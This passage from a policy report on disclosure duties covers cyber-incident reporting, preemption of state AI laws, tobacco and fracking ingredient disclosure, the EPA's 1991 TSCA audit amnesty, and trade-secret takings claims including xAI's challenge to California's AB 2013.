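Companies mostly argue that broad duties duplicate existing ones, cost too much, burden small firms and create security risks. Duplication is the best supported of these complaints. Crain pointed out that the Department of Homeland Security had counted 52 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, in effect or proposed. CIRCIA exempts a company that has already sent a substantially similar report to another agency, if that agency has an agreement to share it with CISA. But the draft rule didn't identify any existing requirement that would qualify.

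The argument that reporting is too burdensome is weaker for the average company than for CISA. Crain objected that staff would have to write reports while still fighting an attack, but CISA replies that companies can send a short first report and add details later. CISA expected between 83,760 and 463,850 reports over eight years from 316,244 entities, an average of one from each about every five to thirty years. For CISA, however, that means up to 58,000 reports a year, and Crain doubted that it could hire enough experts to read them. More reports would help CISA little if it couldn't read them, though it could also solve that problem by sorting them better.

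Small firms have a stronger case for narrower duties under CIRCIA than under the AI laws. The draft CIRCIA rule would cover some small businesses because they operate sensitive systems, and a failure at a small supplier can still stop a large plant. SB 53 exempts small firms from its main duties. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted only one company, OpenAI, that was publicly known to meet both of SB 53's thresholds. Others may meet them without it being known, since developers don't have to publish how much computing they used.

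Even confidential reports raise security concerns. Participants in CISA's meetings worried about details of many companies' defenses and unrepaired weaknesses being held in one place. CIRCIA exempts the reports from public records requests and bars regulators from using their contents for enforcement, but neither protection would stop a hacker who broke into CISA. CISA could reduce that risk by collecting less technical detail in each report while still covering as many companies and incidents, and it has signaled that it may do this.

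### Federal preemption

AI companies also use the duplication argument to ask for one national law in place of many state ones. Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, would remove the state duties and so end disputes over their scope. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban.

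President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too onerous. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and SB 53 took effect as planned.

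A developer can largely prepare one set of documents for the three frontier laws passed so far, although fifty different disclosure laws would be a burden. SB 53 also lets California's emergency office accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard, if a suitable one exists, in place of its own. If Congress preempted the state laws without replacing them, developers would lose their main American duty to report catastrophic risks, because the order behind the Commerce Department's proposal is no longer in force.

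## What did tobacco and fracking companies agree to disclose?

Cigarette makers and fracking companies both accepted duties to list the chemicals they use, but on negotiated terms that let them withhold the most revealing details. The cigarette makers gave the US government a list of additives that did not name any company or brand. Fracking companies named the chemicals they put into each well but could leave out those they considered trade secrets. Both arrangements are still in place.

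### One list for every cigarette

In 1981 the US Surgeon General reported that the Public Health Service couldn't assess the risks of cigarette additives because manufacturers hadn't told it which additives they used. The consumer group Public Citizen and several medical associations quoted the report in a 2001 court filing, *Brief Amici Curiae in Support of Defendants-Appellants Requesting Reversal*.

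Congress responded with the *Comprehensive Smoking Education Act* (1984), which required everyone who made, packaged or imported cigarettes to send the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) an annual list of the ingredients added to the tobacco. The list was not to identify the company or the brand, and it didn't have to include quantities. Several companies could file through one representative.

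HHS had to treat the list as a trade secret. A custodian kept it in a locked cabinet and recorded the name of everyone who read it. Each reader received written instructions not to pass it on. A congressional committee could ask for a copy, but HHS then had to notify whoever had submitted the list. The San Diego Reader described the secrecy as a compromise written into the bill.

A small invented market shows how much the list left out. It has three brands:

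| Brand | Additives |
|---|---|
| Red | Cocoa, ammonia compound |
| Blue | Menthol, licorice extract, sugar |
| Gold | Cocoa, sugar, glycerin |

The government receives six names in alphabetical order: ammonia compound, cocoa, glycerin, licorice extract, menthol and sugar. An official can't tell from this list whether Red, one of the three brands, contains the ammonia compound. Each additive could be in one, two or all three brands, which gives seven possibilities per additive and 7^6, or 117,649, for all six. Red could contain any combination of the six, or none, and the official can be sure only that it contains no additive missing from the list.

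According to Public Citizen's brief, manufacturers used ammonia compounds to convert nicotine into a form that enters the smoke more readily, and the industry regarded this technology as the "soul of Marlboro". A combined list of companies' ingredients would show that ammonia was used, but not which company's cigarettes it had made more addictive.

The arrangement gave government scientists the names of additives to investigate, and HHS had to report to Congress on any additive it judged to be a health risk. The companies kept their recipes secret from rivals and the public, and even HHS couldn't connect an additive to a brand.

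### The companies publish 599 additives

The list stayed secret until 1994. After news organizations reported some of the ingredients, the companies published the names of 599 additives on April 13, a day before their executives were due to appear at a congressional hearing. The Roanoke Times' *Cigarette Additives Disclosed* (1994) attributed the decision to pressure from Congress.

The companies presented the list as evidence of safety. R.J. Reynolds said that an independent panel of toxicologists, working at the industry's request, had found every additive safe in the amounts used, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). The Independent's *Tobacco firms publish cherished secrets* reported that Representative Henry Waxman, a leading critic of the industry, replied that he wouldn't trust its "so-called independent experts". In a statement in the Winston-Salem Chronicle's *The Cigarette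 Ingredient Controversy* (1994), Philip Morris said its additives were all either common foods or on a federal list of approved food ingredients, and that it submitted them to HHS every year.

But smokers burn additives and inhale the resulting smoke. Public Citizen's brief cites research by government scientists, who noted that eugenol, a flavor compound, is 250 times more toxic to rodents when they inhale it than when they eat it. The annual filing didn't show that additives were safe either, because the 1984 Act didn't require anyone to test or approve them.

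Publication did let outsiders investigate individual additives. The lawyers behind the brief looked up some of the 599 in a government toxicology database and found several that can injure the lungs or airways. But they couldn't say which brands contained these additives or in what amounts, so they couldn't estimate anyone's exposure. David Satcher, then head of the Centers for Disease Control, told Congress that his agency didn't know what harmful byproducts the additives might produce when burned together.

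### Massachusetts asks about brands

A 1996 Massachusetts law required each tobacco manufacturer to give the state health department a list of the additives in every brand, in descending order of quantity. The First Circuit's *Philip Morris Inc. v. Reilly* (2001), an appeals court opinion that the full court later replaced, describes two conditions for publishing a list. The department needed a reasonable scientific basis for concluding that publication could reduce health risks, and the state's attorney general had to advise that publication wouldn't unconstitutionally take the company's property. The company then had 60 days' notice and could withdraw the brand from the state or change the recipe.

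The tobacco companies already gave Texas the brand-by-brand information that Massachusetts wanted, and Texas kept it confidential. They were therefore willing to tell a regulator what was in each brand, and their main dispute with Massachusetts was over who else might see it.

*Hiding in the Shadows* (Velicer and Glantz, 2015) reconstructs Philip Morris's campaign against the law from internal industry documents. The company hired a communications firm, which recruited gas station and convenience store associations to object. These associations warned that cigarette makers would leave the state and that local shops would lose business. The firm also argued that food makers would be the next to lose their recipes. The tobacco companies stayed away from the health department's public hearing, and their allies sent written comments.

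Philip Morris also paid for a national poll of 2,000 adults in 1997. About three-quarters supported disclosure of cigarette ingredients. Velicer and Glantz give two different figures for the share who wanted the formula of each brand, about a third in one place and 68% in another. The pollsters also tested arguments against disclosure. The most persuasive was that 50 states shouldn't have 50 different sets of rules, which three-quarters of smokers thought was a good argument. A majority also liked the argument that states had no need to act because the federal government already reviewed every ingredient for safety.

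The companies also made that argument in court, claiming that federal law, with its anonymous list, ruled out a state law requiring brand-by-brand lists. An appeals court rejected this claim in *Philip Morris v. Harshbarger* (1997), according to Tobacco Control Laws' case summary. The companies also volunteered to run a study that they said would let the state estimate the chemicals in every brand's smoke, but Velicer and Glantz call that claim inaccurate. The state law never produced public lists, because the companies won a second challenge in 2002 on the ground that publication would take their trade secrets without compensation.

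Until 2009, the federal government did not know which ingredients went into which tobacco brands. That year, the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco and required manufacturers to tell the agency which ingredients, and how much of each, went into every brand and sub-brand. FDA scientists could now find out, for example, how much ammonia a particular brand contained. Smokers still couldn't, because, as Velicer and Glantz note, the FDA keeps the ingredient information secret on trade-secret grounds.

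The 1984 arrangement kept brand recipes from federal regulators for 25 years, and its successor still keeps them from the public. Congress never repealed the older duty, so 15 U.S.C. § 1335a still requires the anonymous list every year.

### FracFocus

Fracking companies pump water, sand and chemicals into a well at high pressure to crack the rock and release oil or gas. People living nearby wanted to know what the chemicals were, mainly because they feared for their drinking water. In April 2011 the Ground Water Protection Council and the Interstate Oil and Gas Compact Commission launched FracFocus, an online registry backed by the industry. Companies file a form for each well, and anyone can read it.

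FracFocus began as a voluntary scheme, but states soon built it into their laws. *Legal Fractures in Chemical Disclosure Laws* (Konschnik, Holden and Shasteen, 2013) reports that eleven states directed or allowed companies to report there by April 2013. Three years later, 28 states required disclosure and 23 of them directed companies to FracFocus. Using FracFocus saved states from having to build a registry and gave companies a common form that many states accepted.

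The form also let companies withhold trade secrets. In an example from a talk published by PA Environment Daily (2026), the form gives a product's name but lists one of its ingredients only as a code, with the word "proprietary" in place of its identification number. Companies sometimes gave a chemical family instead, and EPA (2015) includes an appendix of these families.

Konschnik and her colleagues at Harvard Law School concluded that states shouldn't accept a filing with the FracFocus registry as compliance with their disclosure laws. They criticized the registry over late filings, its lack of state-specific requirements and its inconsistent treatment of trade secrets (UPI, 2013). FracFocus replied that the researchers had misrepresented its relationship to state regulators. That objection was reasonable, since a registry doesn't write or enforce state law. But a state that uses FracFocus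 as its filing system still has to check the forms, or companies will in practice decide for themselves what counts as a trade secret.

The EPA studied fracking disclosure forms from 2011 to 2013 and found that companies had withheld 11% of ingredients. According to Hart Energy, at least one ingredient was missing from the forms for 70% of wells. The two figures are compatible because each form lists many ingredients. If every form listed ten, and each ingredient had an independent 11% chance of being withheld, about 69% of forms would be missing at least one.

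*Hydraulic fracturing chemicals reporting* (Konschnik and Dayalu, 2016) examined a larger sample of 96,449 forms submitted between March 2011 and April 2015. Companies withheld 16.5% of ingredients on the forms filed from 2013 onward, according to Inside Climate News' *What Chemicals Are Used in Fracking?*. Konschnik had expected companies to grow more comfortable with disclosure as more states adopted the registry. Differences in how the two teams cleaned their data may explain some of the gap between this figure and the EPA's 11%, but the comparison gives no sign that companies were becoming more open.

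### Separating the chemicals from the products

Companies said they withheld chemical names to stop rivals from copying their products. To address this concern, an advisory panel to the Department of Energy proposed the systems approach. A company would list its products in one place and all the chemicals in the well in another, without showing which chemicals belonged to which product.

For example, suppose a company uses two products in a well. One reduces friction and contains chemicals P and Q. The other kills bacteria and contains R and S. A conventional form lists P and Q under the friction reducer, so a rival can see its ingredients. A systems form lists the two products and the four chemicals separately, so the friction reducer could contain any of 15 combinations. A chemist could rule out many of these from what each chemical does, but a real form lists more products and chemicals,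 which makes this harder. A resident who wants to test a water well still gets all four chemical names.

Baker Hughes, a large supplier of fracking fluids, proposed a similar format soon after the panel. According to Trellis, the company said it could disclose "100 percent of the chemical ingredients" without giving away its formulas. FracFocus adopted the approach and said this made it "impossible" for users to connect an ingredient to a product. Trickey, Hadjimichael and Sanghavi report in *Public reporting of hydraulic fracturing chemicals in the USA, 2011–18* that encouragement to use the format became widespread in 2016.

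The early evidence was promising. Konschnik and Dayalu found that withholding was more than 75% lower when companies listed chemicals without attributing them to products. A drop of that size would cut a withholding rate of 16.5% to about 4%. However, companies chose the format themselves, and those that did may have been more willing to disclose anyway. At a 4% rate, about a third of forms with ten ingredients would still have at least one ingredient withheld.

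The systems approach made fuller disclosure possible but didn't require it, and later figures don't show the fall in secrecy that its supporters hoped for. Underhill et al. (2024) found that companies used 728 million pounds of trade-secret chemicals in 2014 and 2.96 billion pounds in 2022. They give the average increase as 43.7% a year, although the two totals imply compound growth of about 19%. Weight also rises when companies drill more wells or use more fluid in each, so the share of ingredients withheld could have fallen while the total weight grew. In Pennsylvania, though, 75% of forms still contain at least one hidden chemical, according to the talk in PA Environment Daily.

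FracFocus opened a new data site in December 2023 and was still adding features in March 2026. It now also accepts forms for wells unrelated to oil and gas, such as geothermal wells.

### Halliburton's claims in Wyoming

Four environmental groups challenged fracking companies' secrecy claims in Wyoming. Since 2010 the state had required companies to give its oil and gas commission the names, identification numbers and concentrations of their fracking chemicals. Companies could ask for confidentiality, and the commission's supervisor withheld from the public record any names and numbers that qualified as trade secrets, according to Midpage's *Powder River Basin Resource Council v. Wyoming Oil & Gas Conservation Commission* (2014). The groups asked for the withheld names and sued when the supervisor refused. They argued that the companies hadn't supported their confidentiality requests with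 facts, according to the law firm Holland & Hart. Halliburton, an oilfield services company, joined the case on the state's side.

A trial judge ruled for the commission in March 2013, finding that the supervisor had acted reasonably. A year later the Wyoming Supreme Court reversed the decision. It held that the judge should have followed the procedure in the state's public records law instead of reviewing the supervisor's decision as an ordinary administrative one. It also adopted the narrower definition of a trade secret that federal courts use for public records requests. It sent the case back to the trial court without ordering the commission to release any names. The law firm Orrick's *Pyrrhic Victory For Parties Seeking Fracking Fluid Disclosures* warned that the groups might be losing their wider effort to get disclosure despite winning the appeal.

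The groups then settled with the commission and Halliburton. Earthjustice's *Wyoming to Strengthen Fracking Chemical Disclosure in Response to Citizen Pressure* presents the settlement as a victory. One board member of a plaintiff group said it went a long way toward closing the loophole, "if properly administered". The groups won stricter handling of secrecy claims, but companies could still make such claims, and the result depended on the same commission that had granted the earlier ones.

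### Did aggregation protect recipes and inform the public?

The companies defend aggregation by saying that it tells people what they need to know while hiding recipes from rivals. This defense works much better for the systems approach than for the cigarette list. A resident near a well needs to know which chemicals went into that well and has little use for the recipe of each product. The systems approach provides this by combining the chemicals from all the products used in a well into one list for that well. Smokers choose between brands, but the cigarette list combined the ingredients of all the brands, so smokers couldn't use it to compare them.

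Someone investigating an illness needs both to link chemicals to a company and to rule chemicals out. A resident can confirm from a FracFocus form that a company reported a particular chemical in a well, but can't rule a chemical out if the form withholds any names. The official with the cigarette list could rule out an additive but couldn't trace one to a particular company.

The cigarette makers may also have had few secrets to protect. They told the court in Massachusetts that rivals couldn't mimic their blends with available technology. *Cigarette company trade secrets are not secret* describes 100 internal reports, written between 1937 and 2001, in which seven major companies analyzed their competitors' cigarettes. The companies measured additives and flavorings, tracked changes over time, and used the results when choosing their own ingredients. The reports don't prove that a company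 could reproduce a rival's cigarette exactly, and a complete official list might have saved it some work. But they suggest that smokers knew far less about what was in a brand than its competitors did.

Colorado later adopted a disclosure law with no trade-secret exemption. Since July 31, 2023, anyone supplying chemicals for underground oil and gas operations there has had to give the state each product's trade name and a list of its chemicals, according to ECMC, the state's oil and gas regulator. *Oil and Gas Companies in Colorado Used Banned Toxic Chemicals, Part Two*, in the Pagosa Daily Post, reported that operators responded by listing chemicals they had left off their FracFocus forms. Many companies apparently didn't file at all. *Oil & Gas Chemicals Still Secret in Colorado* (Horwitt, 2025), a report for environmental and health campaigners, found little compliance almost two years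 after the law took effect.

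## Did lower penalties bring out the chemical industry's unreported studies?

In 1991 the EPA offered chemical companies fixed, capped penalties if they searched their files and handed over health studies they should already have reported. By 1996 it had settled with 123 companies, according to the EPA's *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)*. The offer brought out toxicity studies, but the EPA never carried out the part of the program on environmental contamination, because companies disputed what they had to report.

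The duty behind the program is section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, which took effect on January 1, 1977. It applies to anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical. If they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment, they must tell the EPA immediately, unless they know the EPA already has it. According to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*, Congress was responding to concern that manufacturers had been slow to disclose dangers, such as those of vinyl chloride, which caused a rare liver cancer in workers.

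Cigarette makers file their list every year, but under section 8(e) a chemical company reports only when it learns something worrying, so the EPA can't tell a company with no bad results from one that has withheld them. The duty covers information a company has or knows about and doesn't require it to look for more. However, the EPA warns in its guidance that negligence or deliberately avoiding information is no excuse.

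### What counts as a substantial risk?

The EPA published a policy statement in 1978 explaining which information companies should report. It asked them to consider how serious an effect was and how likely it was to occur. The more serious the effect, the less evidence of exposure a company needed before it had to report. For cancer and birth defects, the EPA presumed that people would be exposed.

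By 1991 the EPA had found that some companies were applying a stricter test before they reported anything. Suppose a company tests a solvent on rats three times. Two studies find nothing, and the third finds significantly more tumors than in untreated rats. The company's toxicologists weigh all three in a "weight-of-the-evidence" assessment, decide that the solvent probably doesn't cause cancer, and leave the third study unreported. The EPA took the position in its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) that a company should not use such an assessment to discount the tumors.

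The EPA rejected two other reasons for not reporting studies. One was that the dose that caused birth defects had also made the mothers ill, so the chemical might not have harmed the young directly. The other was that the chemical was still in research and development, so nobody was exposed to it.

The companies' reading had some basis in the text, since scientists normally draw a conclusion from all the evidence rather than from one study. The EPA replied that reasonable support for a conclusion usually comes before the conclusion. The EPA's reading suits an early-warning system better, because a company that waits until it is sure may report only after years of exposure, and it can't weigh studies that its competitors have sent to the EPA. However, the EPA must then sort through more false alarms.

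Some companies also complained that the EPA had changed its interpretation, which made them liable for studies they had never thought reportable. They said the penalties were so high that they discouraged companies from auditing old files. The EPA denied changing its interpretation, but it acted on the complaint about penalties.

### The Compliance Audit Program

The EPA announced the Compliance Audit Program on February 1, 1991. A company that joined agreed to search its files and submit every study it found reportable. It would pay $15,000 for each study involving effects in humans and $6,000 for any other study, up to $1 million in total. In return, the EPA gave up any further penalties for reporting those studies late. The EPA said it would make the offer only once and warned that it would actively pursue violations by companies that did not join.

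Each company still used the 1978 policy statement to decide for itself which studies it had to report. If the EPA later found that a company had wrongly left one out, the agency could impose its ordinary penalties.

Each late animal study added $6,000 to a company's penalty until the total reached the $1 million cap at the 167th study. A company with 100 such studies owed $600,000 and had some reason to leave out doubtful ones. A company with 500 owed $1 million and could add another hundred at no extra charge, while gaining protection from penalties on all of them. The companies with the most to report therefore had a reason to submit any study that was arguably reportable, so the number of studies submitted would be a poor measure of how many dangers companies had concealed.

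The EPA wrote in its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program Modification* (1991) that it did not want companies to see a "data dump" as their best course of action. The document revised the program's terms in April, after companies had written to the agency.

| Term | February 1991 | April 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status of a late study | Company agrees that it is a violation | Company neither admits nor denies a violation |
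| Effect on future penalties | Filings count as prior violations | All filings together count as one prior violation |
| Deadline to join | May 2, 1991 | June 18, 1991 |
| Deadline to finish | October 29, 1991 | February 28, 1992, with extensions possible |
| Penalties | $15,000 or $6,000 per study, up to $1 million | Unchanged |

The companies thus won changes to everything in the table except the size of the penalties. The change in legal status may have been worth more to them than lower penalties, because a worker or neighbor suing over a chemical could have quoted an admission in court.

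The EPA also agreed to explain more clearly what it wanted reported. It prepared a guide based on some 150 of its written responses to earlier reports, indexed by type of study. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's trade group, asked for more guidance on damage to the nervous system and on releases into the environment. The EPA set up a panel of staff scientists and invited the association to submit real cases, so that the panel could decide whether each was reportable and explain why. Companies could compare these examples with the studies in their own files before deciding whether to join.

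### The contamination reports

The dispute over contamination continued despite examples. The 1978 policy told companies to report "widespread and previously unsuspected distribution in environmental media", such as a chemical spreading through groundwater, and emergencies such as spills. Companies thinking of joining the program asked what these two passages meant, and the EPA suspended both on June 20, 1991.

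The law still applied while the guidance was suspended, and EPA (1993) told companies to follow the wording of the statute. The guidance had been meant to explain that wording, so a company that had found solvent in a well now had even less help deciding whether to report it. The EPA split the program in two, with companies submitting studies of toxic effects first and contamination data once the agency had written clearer guidance.

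In July 1993 the EPA proposed a new version of the passage on non-emergency contamination. It conceded that the old one could lead companies to report too much, because it didn't mention how toxic the chemical was. Under the proposal, a company would have to report contamination that seriously threatened or might seriously threaten people or wildlife, given the chemical's known or suspected toxicity, and not merely because the chemical was present.

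Companies wanted numerical thresholds for reporting. Some argued that they should never have to report a chemical found at concentrations below the EPA's limit for drinking water. The EPA refused because the same concentration could be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. For example, a trace of solvent in an aquifer that supplies a town affects more people than the same trace beneath an empty field. But without a fixed threshold, companies had to judge for themselves whether the circumstances required a report.

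EPA (2003) recounts that 49 companies and industry associations submitted comments. They wanted "bright lines" between routine and reportable releases, and a decision tree that staff could follow. They also wanted to report only chemicals known, not merely suspected, to be toxic, and only where significant exposure had occurred or was highly probable. EPA accepted much of this wording in its 1995 revision, which specified that the chemical must be "known" to cause serious effects but added that "known" did not mean conclusively proven.

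The companies also argued that the final guidance would in effect be new, so the EPA shouldn't penalize them for failing to follow it in the past. The EPA agreed to apply it only to future reports. An audit of old files then had little purpose, so the EPA closed the program on May 15, 1996, without collecting the contamination data. It announced the final settlements that October.

Penalizing companies under guidance that didn't exist when they made their decisions would have been unfair. But the statute had required them to report substantial risks since 1977, and the EPA could have asked for the old contamination data without penalizing companies for not having reported it. Instead, because of the dispute over the wording, companies didn't have to search their contamination records.

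On June 3, 2003, almost twelve years after the suspension, the EPA restored the passage on emergencies and issued its revised text on other contamination. Companies must now report widespread, previously unsuspected contamination by a chemical known to cause serious harm if significant exposure has occurred or is substantially likely. The EPA also extended the deadline for written reports from 15 working days to 30 calendar days.

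It is still unclear exactly what companies must report under section 8(e). When the EPA recently asked nine companies and trade groups for their views on the reporting, 3M said that parts of the guidance were confusing or out of date, including the thresholds for reporting contamination. The EPA acknowledges the problem with the thresholds. It planned to publish a new draft of the guidance for comment in 2026.

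### The DuPont case

In December 2005 the EPA fined the chemical company DuPont more than $10 million in a section 8(e) case over ammonium perfluorooctanoate, a form of PFOA used to make nonstick coatings. The fine was over ten times the maximum penalty under the audit program. Part of the evidence came from confidential documents supplied by Rob Bilott, a lawyer who had sued DuPont on behalf of people living near one of its plants.

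An employer's or manufacturer's files can reach the EPA in this way only if somebody sues and wins access to them. The case shows that neither the 1991 offer nor the threat of enforcement had brought out all the unreported information. It is weak evidence of how much other companies were holding back, because a regulator learns of such omissions mainly by accident.

A company that withholds a reportable study remains liable however old the study is. EPA (2005) explains that the duty to report continues until the company submits the information or knows that another source has adequately informed the EPA. The audit program had let companies end that liability cheaply, but only for the studies they submitted.

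### What the public can read

A company that reports a study to the EPA can ask to keep parts of the report from the public by claiming them as confidential business information.

The audit program required more than a stamp on the page for confidentiality claims. When it filed, the company had to mark each confidential passage and justify the claim by answering written questions. If it made no claim then, it could not make one later. It also had to supply a public copy with the confidential passages removed. If it wanted to hide the chemical's name, that copy had to give a generic name instead.

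A reader who sees only a chemical's generic name might learn that a certain type of solvent caused tumors in rats but not whether it is the solvent used in their factory. EPA scientists receive the exact name, so they can investigate.

The current rules keep this structure. A 2023 EPA rule requires companies to file confidentiality claims electronically and still provide a public copy. The EPA reviews the justifications for these claims. If a company makes no claim, the EPA posts its report on ChemView, a public website, without further notice. A company that wants secrecy, however, needs only to prepare its reasons in advance.

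### Was the price too low?

The case for leniency is that the EPA had no other practical way to find the studies, since only the companies knew what was in their files. Because discovery was so unlikely, a high penalty mainly gave companies that had already broken the rule a reason to keep quiet. The program let companies calculate the most they could owe before joining, and 123 took part.

But the EPA did more than offer low penalties. It also threatened to pursue companies that stayed out, clarified what it wanted and dropped the admission of guilt, all within a few months. It's therefore not possible to tell from the number of settlements which of these persuaded companies to join. The contamination phase offered the same fixed penalties, but it failed when the EPA and companies couldn't agree on what to collect, which suggests that clarity mattered a great deal.

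The case against the lower penalties is that companies paid very little for having withheld studies. The charge was the same whether a study was one year late or fourteen, and whether a rat study found cancer or a milder reportable effect. Meanwhile, a company could have gone on selling the chemical without a warning that might have driven customers away. EPA now estimates that preparing and filing a report costs a company about $5,100 in staff time. A company that came forward in 1991 paid $6,000 on top of its filing costs, a small sum beside the sales of a successful product. Even if all 123 companies had reached the cap, they would have paid no more than $123 million in total.

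The EPA could ask for far more than the cap when it found violations itself. In 1993 it sought $17 million, 17 times the cap, from Chevron's chemical business for failing to notify it about the production and import of six chemicals, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported. That case concerned a different reporting duty, and the figure is what the EPA asked for, not what Chevron paid.

A low-penalty amnesty may also encourage companies to wait for the next one. The EPA tried to prevent this by calling the program a one-time offer and counting participation as a prior violation, though it weakened the second safeguard in April 1991. In January 1996, a general EPA policy made leniency permanent in a different form. It reduced or removed the part of a fine based on a violation's seriousness if the company disclosed the violation voluntarily and corrected it promptly. The EPA also continued to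 agree to audits with capped penalties case by case. The computer maker Hewlett-Packard agreed to one after the EPA charged it under other parts of the act in 1998, and it paid the full $600,000 cap in 2001, according to EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*.

Companies kept reporting after the audit program. The EPA received 25,222 initial reports under section 8(e) between 1977 and mid-December 2025, or about 515 a year, including those from the program. From 2022 to 2024 it received 552 a year, slightly above the long-run average. This is evidence against the idea that companies generally stopped filing in the hope of another amnesty. Some may still have done so, because companies may also be running more tests than they once did, which would offset the missing reports.

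The recent reports come from about 35 companies a year, nearly all of them large or medium-sized. The EPA says this is because toxicity tests are expensive and smaller firms seldom run them.

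## When does a trade-secret claim defeat a disclosure law?

When a chemical company marks part of a health study as confidential, the EPA can read the passage but the public can't. A law that requires publication doesn't allow this compromise, because information stops being a trade secret once everyone can read it. Companies have argued that a government that publishes their trade secrets must compensate them.

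Companies rely on the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. Courts distinguish two kinds of taking. In a per se taking, the government seizes property or removes a basic right of ownership, such as the right to keep others out, and must pay whatever its reasons. In a regulatory taking, the owner keeps the property, but a rule interferes with it so heavily that fairness requires payment. To decide whether a rule does so, courts weigh three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978): the economic damage to the owner, whether the rule upset reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action, including its public purpose.

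### Monsanto's pesticide studies

The Supreme Court applied the Takings Clause to trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto had given the EPA health, safety and environmental studies to get the registration it needed to sell its pesticides. In 1978 Congress allowed the EPA to disclose such studies and, within limits, to rely on them when a rival applied to register a similar product. Monsanto sued, claiming that both uses took its property.

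The Supreme Court agreed with Monsanto that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause. Whether the EPA would be taking that property depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each study.

| Date of submission | What the law then provided | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No promise of confidentiality | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | EPA could not disclose trade secrets that the company had marked | Yes |
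| From October 1978 | EPA could disclose health and safety data | No |

A company has a weak claim if it submits data knowing that the government may release it, because it has accepted the terms. From October 1978, Monsanto could have kept a study secret by not registering the pesticide. If it applied anyway, it gave up some secrecy in return for the right to sell it. The Court considered this factor, the company's reasonable expectations, strong enough to decide the question without weighing the other two factors.

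The studies from 1972 to 1978 were different because Congress had promised to protect them. Monsanto still couldn't stop their release, because it could sue the federal government for compensation afterward. The Court therefore lifted the injunction a trial judge had granted. Under this ruling, a company can win a Takings Clause claim without preventing the publication of its secret.

### Massachusetts and the cigarette recipes

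The First Circuit reached the opposite result in 2002, when its full bench struck down the Massachusetts law on cigarette ingredients in *Philip Morris v. Reilly*. The lead opinion applied the three factors from *Penn Central*. The tobacco companies had guarded their recipes for decades, and no earlier law had made the recipes public, so the companies could reasonably expect to keep them secret. The opinion called the potential economic damage "tremendous" because a published list would make it much easier to copy a brand.

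Massachusetts needed only a reasonable basis for thinking that publication could reduce health risks. The lead opinion found this benefit too uncertain to justify destroying valuable trade secrets, and held that a state should have to show "more than a possible beneficial effect."

Massachusetts replied, following the reasoning of *Monsanto*, that the companies knew the terms and could stop selling cigarettes in the state. The lead opinion rejected this because the state offered the companies nothing in return except permission to go on selling a legal product. That distinction is open to question, since a pesticide registration is also permission to sell a product. The cases differ more clearly in timing, because Monsanto created its later studies knowing that the EPA could release them, while the cigarette makers had developed many of their recipes long before Massachusetts passed its law.

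Who would see the information also mattered. The companies had accepted confidential reporting in Texas. This suggests that a legislature can avoid most of the constitutional risk by having companies report to a regulator that keeps their trade secrets confidential, though the public then learns much less.

### xAI sues California

California's training-data law, AB 2013, requires publication and has no exemption for trade secrets. xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. In its complaint, xAI called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025).

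A day after suing, xAI posted a limited disclosure as a precaution. It then asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have barred the state from enforcing the law against it during the suit. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) makes three constitutional claims.

xAI argues that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets. It says that publication would end its right to exclude others from this information and would therefore be a per se taking. Alternatively, it argues that the law is a regulatory taking under *Penn Central*. It also says that California has provided no way to compensate it.

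xAI argued that AB 2013 violates free speech because the state may not compel a company to make statements it would rather not make, even factual ones. It also described the law as an attempt to influence the views that models express, since supporters hoped to expose biased training data. Finally, it argued that the law is too vague to follow. AB 2013 doesn't define "dataset", and xAI said it couldn't tell whether a "high-level summary" meant 100 words or 100 pages.

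### Why the judge refused an injunction

Judge Jesus Bernal denied the request on March 4, 2026. PPC Land (2026) reports that xAI won only on standing, its right to bring the case. California had argued that xAI faced no real threat, but the company had disclosed only part of what the law might require and plainly wanted to disclose no more, and the state had declined to rule out enforcement.

The takings claim failed because xAI hadn't identified its secrets. In the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, plaintiffs must describe a trade secret precisely enough to separate it from general knowledge in their field. According to PPC Land, xAI had acknowledged that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, and it had not alleged that its own were unique, unusually large or cleaned in a distinctive way. Bernal accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets,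 but he criticized the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

This requirement means a company must describe a secret in order to protect it, but courts can keep that evidence confidential. In its motion, xAI cited protective orders that shield training data in other lawsuits, including one against OpenAI. xAI could ask for similar protection and show the judge what it doesn't want rivals to see.

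The speech claim came closer to succeeding. Bernal found that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because it gives people information they can use when choosing a model. Courts review such rules less strictly than other compelled speech, but California would still have to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. Bernal wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use information about training data. He also found nothing in the statute to suggest that California wanted to change what models say. xAI had quoted a phrase about biased data, which Bernal traced to a labor federation's arguments for the bill. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces this part of the order.

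However, he thought that later evidence might show that the summaries were of little use to consumers, or that California could have achieved its aim with a narrower law. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning its speech claim, but an injunction requires that success be likely.

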